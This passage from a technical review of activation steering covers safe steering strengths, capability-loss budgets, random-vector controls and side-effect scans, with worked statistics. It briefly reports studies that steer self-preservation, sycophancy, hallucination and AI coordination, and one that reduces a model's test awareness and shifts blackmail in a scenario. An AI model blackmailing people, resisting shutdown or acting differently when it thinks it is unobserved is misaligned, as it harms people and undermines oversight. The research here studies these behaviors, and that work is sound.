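They then ran their main experiment at five evenly spaced strengths within the range, with four answers per prompt at each.

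The limits varied a great deal, even though the strengths were scaled to the typical activation length at the steered layer:

| Model | Smallest limit for any vector | Largest limit for any vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (4B) | ±0.008 | ±0.06 |
| Gemma-3 (12B) | ±0.02 | ±0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | ±0.3 | ±0.8 |

The most fragile vector in Qwen tolerated five times the strength of the most robust one in the smaller Gemma model. Within that Gemma model, the vectors' limits differed by a factor of more than seven. One setting for all vectors would therefore be too weak for some and too strong for others. The researchers left out one behavior in the larger Gemma model, the model's checking that its own work was correct, because they found no usable range for it.

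Choosing a steering strength before measuring the limits can push some vectors past them. An earlier part of the experiment on the smaller Gemma model used a fixed strength of 0.02. When the researchers later measured the limits, they found that three vectors had a limit of 0.008, so those vectors had been run at 2.5 times the safe strength. The researchers kept these results and disclosed the problem. The three vectors accounted for only 3.1% of the total side effects, but their individual results may be inflated.

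The procedure's perplexity test detects only increases, so it would pass text that had become bland. Requiring every answer to pass is stricter than allowing 5% to fail, but the result depends on the number of answers. If 1% of answers collapse at some strength, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no failures, while a sample of 300 has only a 5% chance. A reported range should therefore come with the number of answers, their maximum length and the prompts. It should also stop at the first strength that fails on each side of zero, because perplexity can return to normal at a higher strength while the text is getting worse, as the formal-writing example showed.

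### A minimal set of measures

Four measures, together with answer length, cover the common failures at modest cost:

| Measure | What it detects | What it would miss alone |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output under an unsteered model, compared with baseline in both directions | Incoherent text, stray foreign words, unusually generic prose | The Qwen setting at 1.15 times baseline, where one answer in ten was a loop |
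| Share of answers in which fewer than half the 4-grams are different | Loops | Random words, invented words such as "hostous" |
| Judge's fluency score | Bad grammar, awkward or garbled sentences | The roller-blade answer to "Narrate a conflict" |
| Judge's relevance score | Fixation, changes of topic | A garbled answer that stays on topic |

The steered model's perplexity on human text is a useful supplementary measure. It requires no generation, so it can rule out hopeless steering strengths before the slower tests begin, but a good result doesn't justify skipping those tests.

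## Testing for lost knowledge and reasoning

Steering can make a model's answers wrong more often even when they remain fluent and relevant. To check for this, researchers give the model standard tests with and without steering, at strengths where its text is still readable. One theory predicts how the size of the loss depends on steering strength.

### Why small doses may be cheap

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) argue in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* that the steered behavior changes roughly in proportion to the steering strength, while the chance of answering an unrelated question correctly drops by an amount proportional to the square of the strength. If so, halving the strength would halve the change in behavior but shrink the drop in accuracy by three quarters.

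Their argument rests on three assumptions about how steering changes the activation at the last layer:

- The change at the last layer grows in proportion to the steering strength.
- On prompts about the steered behavior, the change raises the scores of all tokens that fit the behavior, relative to all tokens that don't, by at least a fixed margin.
- On unrelated questions, the change moves the scores of the most likely tokens up or down at random, without favoring right or wrong answers.

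The first two assumptions produce the linear gain. Each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the steered behavior by at least a constant factor, so its probability rises almost linearly in the middle of the range. Multiplying the odds by 2.7 would raise a probability of 25% to about 47%, but would raise a probability of 1% to only about 2.7%. A behavior that the model almost never shows may therefore need strong steering before any gain is visible, and by then the losses elsewhere may be substantial.

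The third assumption explains the quadratic loss. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% and a wrong answer 10%. Suppose also that steering shifts the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities) by a fixed amount, toward the correct answer on half of such questions and away from it on the other half.

| Shift in log-odds | Probability when the shift helps | Probability when it hurts | Average | Average loss |
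|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92.0% | 87.5% | 89.8% | 0.2 points |
| 0.5 | 93.7% | 84.5% | 89.1% | 0.9 points |
| 1 | 96.1% | 76.8% | 86.4% | 3.6 points |

Doubling the shift roughly quadruples the average loss. For small shifts, the gains on some questions almost cancel the losses on others, so the average has no linear term. A small net loss remains because a probability of 90% has much more room to fall than to rise. If the model had started below 50%, the same random shifts would have raised its average slightly.

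The cancellation happens only across many questions, so performance on a single question can get noticeably worse even at a small strength. It also requires a vector that doesn't tend to favor wrong answers. A vector that makes a model agree with users or invent facts could easily favor wrong answers on factual questions, and the loss would then grow in proportion to the strength from the start.

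The theorem that Wolf and colleagues prove is weaker than this argument:

P(α) ≤ P₀ / [ P₀ + (1 − P₀) · c · (1 + kα²) ]

Here P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, P(α) is the probability at steering strength α, k sets how fast the loss grows, and c is a positive number no larger than 0.5. The formula gives an upper bound on the steered model's performance. It implies that large strengths damage performance on many questions, but it can't show that small strengths are safe, because the true value could be far below the bound.

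The ceiling also starts well above P₀. If P₀ is 0.6 and c is 0.25, the ceiling at zero strength is 0.86. With k in the range the paper reports, it falls to 0.6 only at a strength of about 5. The theorem also holds only with a certain probability, which is one half for a question with four possible answers. The case for small strengths therefore depends on the cancellation argument and on experiments.

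Wolf and colleagues steered a base Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters toward harmless and non-racist answers, and its chat version toward harmful and racist ones. They tested the same vectors on 100 MMLU questions in each of three subjects (international law, medical genetics and high school computer science). The probability of the correct answer was highest near zero steering strength and fell toward 25%, the level of random guessing, as the strength increased in either direction. At a strength of 2.5, the probability of the steered behaviors had risen from below 50% to above 50%, while the loss on MMLU was still modest. The chat model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, was also highest near zero strength.

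These results fit the theory but are a weak test of it. The researchers fitted the constants in their curves to the data, and any smooth curve that peaks at zero looks like a parabola near the peak. The position of the peak is more informative, since a vector that systematically favored wrong answers would have moved it. The researchers also tested the third assumption directly by measuring how steering shifted the ten most likely tokens relative to the correct answer. The shifts went both ways and formed roughly a bell curve, whose width grew in proportion to the steering strength. But the vectors concerned harmfulness and racism, which have little to do with medical genetics. The theory may work less well for a vector closer to the subject of the test.

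### Setting a budget for losses

To manage this trade-off, a developer can set a limit on capability loss, then choose the steering strength with the largest gain within that limit. Raj tested this rule with CAA on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The tests covered seven behaviors: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction, self-preservation, preference for immediate rewards, and coordination with other AI systems. Raj steered each behavior up and down in each model, which gave 56 combinations.

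For each combination, Raj built the vector from one set of examples and used a second set to choose the layer where steering changed the behavior most. Raj tested capability only after this step, trying four strengths in the chosen direction and measuring accuracy on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene). The model could lose no more accuracy than the budget allowed on any of the three, and the budgets were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. If no strength both helped and stayed within the budget, Raj left the model unsteered.

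Raj then froze the setting and tested it on questions not used to choose it: 1,500 each from MMLU and HellaSwag, and 1,172 from ARC-Challenge. Raj did not retry settings that failed. This separate test matters because searching for the strongest setting that passes tends to select some that passed by luck.

The rule also required both the measured loss and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy to be within the budget, so steering could fail because the result was too uncertain. Raj calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which drew random samples of the questions with replacement 10,000 times and recorded how much the change in accuracy varied. Each question's steered and unsteered results stayed together. For a sample of this size, a calculation by hand gives nearly the same interval.

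Suppose a benchmark has 1,500 questions. Steering turns 60 correct answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, so accuracy falls by 30/1,500, or 2.0 points. Counting each new error as −1, each new correct answer as +1 and every unchanged result as 0:

variance = 90/1,500 − 0.02² = 0.0596

standard error = √(0.0596/1,500) ≈ 0.0063

lower bound = −0.020 − 1.96 × 0.0063 ≈ −0.032

The true loss could plausibly be as large as 3.2 points, so this setting meets a 5-point limit but not a 3-point one. If the proportions of changed answers stayed the same, about 2,300 questions would be enough to bring the lower bound within 3 points.

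Comparing results question by question makes the estimate much more precise. If accuracy fell from 60% to 58%, treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions would put the lower bound at a loss of 5.5 points. The number of answers that change in each direction also affects the lower bound. If steering had turned 30 answers wrong and none right, the net loss would still be 2.0 points, but the lower bound would be a loss of 2.7 and the setting would pass. Papers should report both counts because few readers could work them out from the net change.

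The budget had a large effect on how many settings passed the final tests:

| Budget | Combinations with a setting to test | Settings that kept both the gain and the capabilities | Share of tested settings | Share of all 56 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

With a 1-point budget, the usual result was no steering. Of the 24 settings that remained, 23 still changed the behavior on new examples, but only nine (37.5%) stayed within the budget. Loss of capability was therefore the main obstacle, though that percentage probably makes it look worse than it was. If steering corrected 45 of 1,500 answers and made another 45 wrong, there would be no net loss, but the lower bound would be a loss of 1.2 points and the setting would fail. Raj acknowledges that such uncertainty may explain some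 of the failures. A developer who can't accept a loss of more than 1 point needs a larger test.

Raising the limit from 3 points to 5 added only three successful combinations. At 3 points, successes ranged from 8 of 14 for Mistral to 12 of 14 for Qwen. The benchmark closest to the limit was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other three models, so a check that used only MMLU would have passed some settings that failed on HellaSwag.

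### Losses the budget did not cover

A budget limits losses only in the abilities it measures. Raj ran the settings chosen with the 3-point budget on two further tests that had not influenced the choice. The average loss on GSM8K was 10.24 points, more than three times the budget. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by an average of 6.63%. Both losses tended to be larger at higher relative strengths, with rank correlations of 0.57 for GSM8K and 0.82 for the loss of predictive accuracy on WikiText-2.

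With 64 questions, even a large measured loss in a single setting can be inconclusive. If steering turned 10 right answers wrong and 4 wrong answers right, the measured loss would be 9.4 points, but the 95% interval would run from a loss of 20.6 points to a gain of 1.9. Averaging over 56 combinations reduces the uncertainty, but every combination used the same questions, so the whole average would be affected if steering disrupted the answers to these questions unusually easily. The evidence for a loss is good, but the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

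GSM8K differs from the three protected benchmarks in subject and also in format, since the model has to write out a solution. The result therefore also doesn't show that mathematics is more fragile than knowledge. Asking the same mathematics questions in both formats would show whether subject or format explains the result.

### Small losses and what they mean

Some tests have found almost no damage. In an early example, Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL toward the topic of weddings and tested it on ConceptNet, a collection of general knowledge. The model had to complete 29,774 sentences such as "A salad spinner is used to remove", where the correct answer is "water". Steering had a negligible effect on how often the correct word was among the model's K most likely next tokens, across a range of values of K.

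The sample was large, but the test was easy to pass. The steering topic, weddings, has almost nothing to do with test items such as salad spinners, so any shifts should be random and mostly cancel. Each answer was a single token, and at larger values of K the correct word could fall several places in the ranking without affecting the score. Turner and colleagues also note that they did not examine effects on reasoning. Their result is good evidence that one vector left simple associations intact in one small model from 2019, but it supports little beyond that.

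A newer set of results needs careful reading. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested six models on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. They used CAA to steer toward and away from three behaviors: preference for immediate rewards, opposition to LGBTQ rights, and the model's awareness of what it is. They describe performance as "virtually unchanged", with maximum changes "typically below 5%". Their appendix gives the scores without steering and at strengths of 1.5 and −1.5 for each behavior:

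| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, six steered settings | TriviaQA, unsteered | TriviaQA, six steered settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6 | 66.5 to 67.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 32.6 to 33.6 |
| Llama 7B | 59.6 | 51.1 to 56.0 | 47.0 | 43.3 to 46.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 46.1 | 42.9 to 58.4 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2 | 75.0 to 78.4 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 81.1 to 81.4 | 64.2 | 64.2 |

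The largest change in the table is a 12.3-point gain from steering Qwen 7B away from self-awareness. The largest loss is 8.5 points, for Llama. All six steered settings lowered Llama's MMLU score, by 6.0 points on average, and four of them lowered it by at least 5. "Typically below 5%" is correct in that 10 of the 12 maximum changes are smaller than that, but Llama's MMLU losses are large enough to matter to a developer using the model.

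Some of the small changes aren't reassuring either. Gemma scored 22.0 on MMLU in every setting, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. A model could get this score by giving the same letter every time, in which case steering would have no knowledge to remove. The unsteered Qwen 7B scored 20 points lower than the smaller Qwen 3B, which is also odd. Perhaps the scoring program couldn't read many of its answers, and steering changed how often this happened. If so, the 12.3-point gain would have little to do with knowledge.

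For the four Qwen models, all 24 steered TriviaQA scores equal the unsteered score to the first decimal place. Qwen 7B's score stayed at exactly 18.0 every time, which is hard to explain if a steering vector can move its MMLU score by 12 points. One possible explanation is that steering wasn't active during the TriviaQA runs.

Li and colleagues used these results to argue that general damage does not explain the effects of steering on harmful requests, their main subject. The argument is reasonable for the largest Qwen models, whose MMLU scores were high and changed by at most about 3 points. It is weaker for Llama, and Gemma's MMLU scores can't support it.

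Three checks would catch most of these problems. Without steering, the model should score well above chance and close to what other researchers have found for it. The results should separate wrong answers from unreadable ones. At least a few individual answers should change when steering is on, even if the total score doesn't.

Steering can also improve reasoning, which makes a single capability score harder to interpret. Maraia and colleagues developed a steering method for syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A small network predicts what the model's activation would be if letters replaced the content words, turning "All flowers need water" into "All X need Y". Steering then moves the real activation toward the prediction. They scored six models on accuracy, with a penalty for doing better when the logic agreed with common sense. The average score rose from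 58.1 to 97.0 out of 100 in English, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

The large gain in formal logic doesn't rule out a loss on factual tasks. In one example, the premises are that all things with fins live in the desert and that dolphins have fins. A model should accept "dolphins live in the desert" as a valid conclusion from these premises, but reject it when asked where dolphins actually live. The method deliberately weakens the influence of plausibility, which is useful evidence in a factual question, so its effects on factual answers may not be random. Anyone using such a method should test formal logic and factual knowledge separately, because averaging the scores could hide a loss in one behind a gain in the other.

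### What multiple-choice tests miss

A multiple-choice test usually compares only the probabilities of the listed answers. Suppose a badly damaged model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.4%, each of three wrong letters 0.1%, and nonsense the remaining 99.3%. The test would count this as correct, but a user would almost certainly see nonsense. To guard against this, Wolf and colleagues also had the models write full answers and measured the correct answer's probability among all possible tokens. The results were similar.

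Accuracy also doesn't show when a model becomes less confident in the correct answer. If steering lowers the probability of the correct option from 90% to 40% and raises the other three to 20% each, the model's top choice is still correct. The probability of the correct option would show the decline long before accuracy changed.

Errors can add up over the steps of a written solution. If a model gets each step of an eight-step problem right 99% of the time, it solves the whole problem 92.3% of the time. If steering lowers the success rate per step to 98%, the overall rate falls to 85.1%, a loss of 7.2 points, whereas a one-step question would lose only 1 point. Real models sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, so their losses may not follow this pattern exactly.

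The amount of steering can also differ. In Raj's experiments, steering started with the model's answer and continued at every token it wrote, so the vector acts about once on a one-letter answer and hundreds of times on a long solution. HellaSwag's answers are longer, but the benchmark supplies them and the model only judges which is most likely. None of the three protected benchmarks required the model to write anything of its own.

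Raj's test of written answers found failures that this can miss. It used 24 prompts for each of three behaviors, again with the settings chosen under the 3-point budget. Steering Llama 3.1 away from refusal left 7 of 24 answers unfinished after 4,096 tokens, and steering it toward hallucination left 5 of 24 unfinished. The unsteered models had no such failures. Raj excluded the affected prompts from scoring by an LLM judge, so the judge's average scores don't reflect these failures.

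The hallucination vector also had an unexpected effect on written answers. On two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, steering moved the answers in the intended direction in seven of eight conditions. In written answers, the average hallucination score on a scale from 0 to 4 rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj steered toward hallucination or away from it. The increase is small and was scored by the same unchecked judge, but the vector clearly did not reduce hallucination in written answers the way it had in multiple-choice answers.

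The tests used to choose the steering strength should include a task in which the model writes out its answer, so that a poor result can still change the choice. GSM8K is suitable because a program can check the final number, and its full test set has 1,319 problems. A sample of 64 could miss a 3-point loss, which is only about two problems. Unfinished answers should count as wrong, and their number should be reported separately.

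## Using random directions as a control

When a steered model loses 6 points on a test, the cause may be the concept in the vector, or it may be that adding any vector of that size disturbs the model. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same size helps to tell these explanations apart. A better vector might avoid damage that is specific to one direction, but if any vector would do the damage, only weaker or more limited steering will help. Random vectors also help to show whether a change in the steered behavior comes from the concept at all.

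### Three ways to build a control

Only the vector should differ between the two runs. Both should use the same layer, steered tokens and prompts, and the same random seeds if the model's output is sampled.

The simplest control is a norm-matched random direction. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a researcher draws 4,096 independent numbers from a bell curve centered on zero, then rescales the result to the length of the steering vector. Vectors drawn this way (Gaussian vectors) are equally likely to point in any direction. If they have as large an effect as the steering vector, the size of the added vector is enough to explain the effect.

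Shuffled labels test how the vector was built. Before averaging the differences as in CAA, the researcher flips a coin for each pair of examples and swaps its two members on heads:

v_shuffled = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability

The result is then rescaled to the original length. Because it comes from the same texts and the same calculation, it tests whether the labels matter or whether any average of differences from these examples would have the same effect.

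The remaining control deals with the fact that two vectors of equal length can disturb a model very unequally. The researcher measures the KL divergence that the steering vector causes on unrelated prompts, then adjusts the strength of a random vector until it causes the same amount. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, a procedure for auditing claims about steering, give an approximation for small pushes:

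KL ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv

The Fisher information matrix F measures how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to a push in each direction. KL grows with the square of the strength α, so a random vector that causes a KL of 0.025 needs about twice the strength to reach 0.1. The formula is approximate, so the exact strength has to be found by search. Luo and colleagues measured KL over 16 tokens on neutral prompts and accepted values from 0.09 to 0.11. They set every strength without looking at the behavior scores, so they could not tune a control toward the result they wanted.

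For a damage check, the norm-matched control is usually the better choice. KL on unrelated prompts is itself a measure of damage, so matching it hides part of the damage the check is meant to detect. KL matching suits tests of whether a vector changes the steered behavior more than an equally disruptive random vector does.

### Why a nearly perpendicular vector can do damage

A random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to the vector for any given concept. The squared entries of a random vector of length 1 sum to 1, and all entries have the same distribution, so in d dimensions each squared entry averages 1/d. If we rotate the axes so that the concept lies along the first one, the cosine between the two vectors is the random vector's first entry. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about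 0.016. About 95% of random vectors then have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, and fewer than one in a billion have a cosine above 0.1. Luo and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.014 in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, which matches the value expected for about 5,000 dimensions.

A random vector that is perpendicular to one concept can still affect the model's answer through other directions. Suppose the answer depends on 400 of the model's 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. About 10% of a random vector's squared length lies in those 400, so its component there is about 31% as long as the whole vector. Adding a large multiple of the vector could easily change the answer.

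Adding a large vector, whether random or meaningful, can also weaken the activation's original content. Most current transformers rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer processes it. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation makes the total 1.41 times as long, so rescaling shrinks the original content to 71% of its usual size. A perpendicular vector 0.3 times as long as the activation shrinks it only to 96%.

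### How clearly concept vectors beat random ones

Raj compared each of the 109 distinct steering settings from the capability-budget experiment with 20 control vectors of each of the three kinds. The probability of the answer that steering was meant to favor rose by an average of 0.124 with CAA and by less than 0.004 with every control. Raj matched the KL-matched vectors to CAA on 48 prompts about the other six behaviors, requiring their divergence to be within 10% of CAA's. The search for a match failed in 18% of attempts in Mistral but in less than 1% in each of the other models.

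An average near zero is limited evidence that random vectors have little effect, because a random vector and its opposite are equally likely, and large effects in opposite directions can cancel. Raj also pooled settings that steer a behavior up with settings that steer it down. If random vectors always raised the score, that would count as a gain in the upward settings and a loss in the downward ones, and the two would cancel.

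Comparing CAA with the best random vectors at each setting avoids both problems. CAA's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the norm-matched vectors in 96% of settings, of the KL-matched vectors in 84%, and of the shuffled-label vectors in 72%. With 20 vectors, that percentile depends almost entirely on the top one or two, and Raj treats these figures as descriptive. The controls also cover only the steered behavior, so it is unknown how much of the 10-point loss on school mathematics a random vector of the same length would have caused.

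Luo and colleagues used far more vectors, but for one behavior at one layer of one model. They steered the Qwen model away from sycophancy and measured the shift in its preference between two answers. CAA's effect was 4.23. They compared it with 960 vectors, all matched by KL divergence:

| Control, 320 vectors each | 95th percentile of the effect | Vectors that beat CAA | Standard deviation of cosine with CAA |
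|---|---|---|---|
| Random in any direction | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Random within the eight directions in which activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

Shuffling, which is meant to remove the concept, left a quarter of the shuffled vectors with a cosine of at least 0.5 with the CAA vector. The four that outperformed the CAA vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. If every pair gave exactly the same difference, shuffling would multiply that difference by the average of the random signs, and rescaling would restore its full length, so every shuffled vector would be the concept vector or its opposite. Real pairs vary more, but the more consistently their differences point one way, the more of the concept survives shuffling and the worse the shuffled vectors are as a control.

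Luo and colleagues estimate the standard deviation of these cosines as

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the CAA vector scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over all pairs. In the Qwen experiment A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more examples doesn't solve the problem. In simulations with 21 sets of stored activations, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

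This overlap may explain why shuffled labels were also the hardest control to beat in Raj's experiment. The control may still contain the concept, so a vector that fails to beat it may still have a specific effect. Papers that use this control should report the cosines, which take seconds to compute and don't require running the model. Swapping the labels in exactly half the pairs also helps, because whatever all the pairs share then cancels completely. Luo and colleagues swapped eight of every 16 pairs in a later experiment. Steering from English toward French beat all three kinds of control in both a Qwen and a DeepSeek model, so a vector with a clear enough effect can beat these controls.

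### Random directions are not neutral

The vectors that Luo and colleagues drew from all directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26% of CAA's. The effects of opposite vectors did not cancel out, so random vectors tended to shift this model's answers the same way. The answer format could be responsible, because in the examples used to build the vector, the answer that disagreed with the user always began with "No". If the test questions had the same format, any disturbance that made "No" more likely would have looked like a reduction in sycophancy. By contrast, Ong and colleagues found almost no effect from random vectors in their study of side effects.

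A single random vector can noticeably shift an ordinary trait of a text. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model as it wrote long stories. Their concept vector was meant to change the share of events that alter relations between characters, as labeled by another language model. The control was one random vector of the same length, made perpendicular to the concept vector. Each condition had 100 stories. At the two highest strengths, the random vector lowered the share of these events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points, with 95% intervals of 1.9 to 11.2 and 2.7 to 12.9.

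At the weaker of those two strengths, the effect of the concept vector depends a good deal on the baseline:

| Steering | Change compared with no steering | Change compared with the random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Toward social events | +17.1 points | +23.7 points |
| Away from social events | −24.4 points | −17.8 points |

If any push would have the same effect as the random vector, comparing the steered model only with the unsteered model would overstate how well the steering vector removes social events and understate how well it adds them. But one random vector can't establish that, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. Another might have raised the share.

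Their pilot study also shows that it is useful to reverse the concept vector, which gives a push of the same length with no extra work. In a Gemma model, steering toward social events at a moderate strength lowered their share by 11.7 points, and steering away from them lowered it by 13.9. The text had degenerated in 22 of 30 stories in one direction and 29 of 30 in the other. When both directions move a score the same way, the likely cause is general damage.

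Random directions can also reduce capability. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that adjusts the steering strength to the context. When the method used random directions to steer toward a single task, average accuracy over 11 tasks fell by between 8 and 33 points, depending on the model and the task. Because the method fits the strengths to the chosen task, these losses don't measure the effect of simply adding a random direction. The fitting also made random directions partly successful on a task using film reviews. A control therefore needs the same tuning as the concept vector. If a researcher tries nine strengths for the concept vector and keeps the best, they should do the same for each random vector.

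Some researchers use vectors for an unrelated concept as controls, but these can have surprisingly large effects. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, a team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's published account of how it tested that model. The experiment steers a model to be less aware that it is being tested, then checks whether it behaves worse. In the open-weight model GLM-5, a vector for a book being on the top or bottom shelf changed the rate of blackmail in a test scenario about as much as the vectors for test awareness did. Steering toward the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, and steering toward the top shelf prevented it. This evidence is thin because it comes from a secondhand summary, and a shelf vector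 has a meaning of its own, unlike a random direction. Still, it suggests that choosing an unrelated topic doesn't make a vector a neutral baseline. Random vectors can also affect whether a model refuses harmful requests, which needs a separate test.

### How many random vectors to use

Suppose 20 random vectors with the same norm as the concept vector lower a benchmark score by 2 points on average, and the concept vector lowers it by 6, more than any of the 20. About 2 points of that drop are typical of adding a random vector of that norm, and the other 4 are specific to the concept vector's direction.

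If the concept vector were no different from a random one, each of the 21 vectors would be equally likely to do the most damage. The chance that it would be the concept vector is 1/21, or about 0.048. In general,

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random vectors and k is the number whose effect is at least as large as the concept vector's. If one random vector had also cost 6 points or more, p would be 2/21, or about 0.095.

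Twenty vectors are therefore barely enough for one test at the usual threshold of 0.05. A researcher who checks three benchmarks should correct for the three tests, typically by multiplying the smallest p-value by 3. With 20 vectors, the result can't be lower than 3/21, or 0.14, however large the damage is. It takes 60 vectors to get below 0.05. Luo and colleagues had this problem with their stricter threshold of 0.01. Their first screen used 100 vectors of each kind, for which the smallest corrected value was 3/101, or about 0.03. With 320 vectors it was 3/321, or 0.009, and CAA passed against both kinds of random vector. CAA failed against shuffled labels, where the value was 5/321, or 0.016.

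The whole range of random results is worth reporting, because a small p-value doesn't show how far the concept vector's effect exceeds the random ones. In the example, the 20 random vectors might all have lowered the score by 1 to 3 points, or by anything from 0 to 5.9 points. The p-value would be 1/21 either way, but the first case is much better evidence that the concept vector is unusual. Testing more random vectors also doesn't make up for using too few questions.

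### What a random control can miss

Outperforming random vectors shows that a steering vector's direction matters, but not that the direction represents what its builder thinks it does. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with NormBank, a collection of judgments about whether a behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. The researchers built CAA vectors from multiple-choice questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then changed which letter stood for which label without changing the vectors.

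The baseline was the average effect of five fixed, norm-matched Gaussian vectors, which was subtracted from CAA's effect. Five vectors are enough for a rough average, but a p-value based on them could never be lower than 1/6. After this subtraction, steering with the original letters moved the answers toward the intended label by 4.63 on a log-probability scale. When the letters were reassigned so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, steering still moved the answers toward the intended label's old letter by 3.00, while the shift toward the label itself was −0.33.

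Much of the original effect was therefore a preference for a letter. Comparison with random vectors couldn't have revealed this, because random vectors don't consistently push the model toward any letter. Shuffling the labels wouldn't have helped either, since swapping the members of a pair swaps the letter along with the meaning. The pattern varied between models and datasets. On one dataset of judgments about whether actions are bad, acceptable or good, the vectors' effects mostly depended on the meaning.

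Luo and colleagues found a similar problem with sycophancy. They tested the vectors on the same facts with a user who was wrong and with a user who was right. Across two models and two scoring methods, steering always raised the score for correcting a mistaken user. In three of the four cases, it also lowered the score for agreeing with a correct user, as a vector for contradicting people would. Without the questions where the user was right, the vectors would have seemed to work, and this serious fault would have been missed.

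## Finding changes in behaviors the vector was not meant to touch

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) distinguishes efficacy (whether steering changes the property it targets) from specificity (whether it changes only that property). Researchers have studied efficacy far more than specificity. Measuring specificity means scoring many behaviors, including some with no obvious connection to the vector.

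### Setting up a scan

Ong and colleagues ran an unusually large scan of 67 behaviors, but its design also works on a smaller scale. They fixed the list before steering anything, so they couldn't drop behaviors that gave awkward results. The list covers core assistant behavior, coding, research, tutoring, support, creative writing and safety. A shorter list should at least include behaviors whose loss would do harm. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* checks unrelated abilities, refusal of harmful requests, and safety when a user words a request to get around the model's defenses.

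The prompts must give each behavior a chance to appear. A question about how tardigrades survive drying out can't reveal a change in how a model treats an angry customer. Ong and colleagues used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding tasks, questions about a supplied document, messages from upset users, creative writing, and borderline harmful requests. They wrote the prompts to invite a behavior without naming it.

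They also tested each prompt set in advance and kept it only if steering changed the intended behavior at least 1.5 times as much as any other. This confirms that the vector changes the behavior it is named after, but it also excludes the prompts with the largest side effects, so the results may understate those effects.

With four answers at each of five strengths, every prompt had 20 scores for each measured behavior. The researchers fitted a straight line to these scores:

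slope = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

Here α is the steering strength, ᾱ is the average strength and s is the judge's score. Suppose the strengths are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the average scores for empathy are 2.1, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.4. The slope is 0.009/0.001, or 9 points per unit of strength. The strengths span 0.04, so at this slope the total shift is 0.36 points on the judge's scale from 1 to 4.

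The average slope over all 96 prompts is one entry in what the researchers call a cross-effect matrix, where each row is a steered behavior and each column is a measured one. They tested each entry by comparing the average slope with how much the slopes varied between prompts. Suppose the average slope is 0.36 and the standard deviation across prompts is 1.2. The standard error is then 1.2/√96, or 0.12, so the average is about 2.9 standard errors from zero. Treating each prompt as one observation prevents 20 answers to the same prompt from counting as 20 independent observations.

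A straight-line fit can miss symmetrical effects, however. If steering lowers empathy equally in both directions, the slope is zero. Ong and colleagues checked for curvature and found little, but they checked only effects that were already significant, and a symmetrical effect would rarely meet that condition. Comparing the score at each end of the range with the unsteered score would catch such effects and requires no new answers.

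### Correcting for thousands of tests

Testing 52 vectors on 66 other behaviors each gives 3,432 results. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 172 of them would look significant even if steering had no side effects at all. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k for which

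pₖ ≤ 0.05 × k/m

and flags the first k results. In the smaller Gemma model it flagged 1,124 of the 3,432, so the cutoff was about 0.016, and on average no more than about 56 of the flagged results should be false alarms.

Multiplying every p-value by the number of tests is reasonable for three benchmarks but would be too strict here. A result would need an original p-value below 0.000015, and many real side effects would not meet that threshold. In a damage check, missing a real effect is usually worse than investigating a false one.

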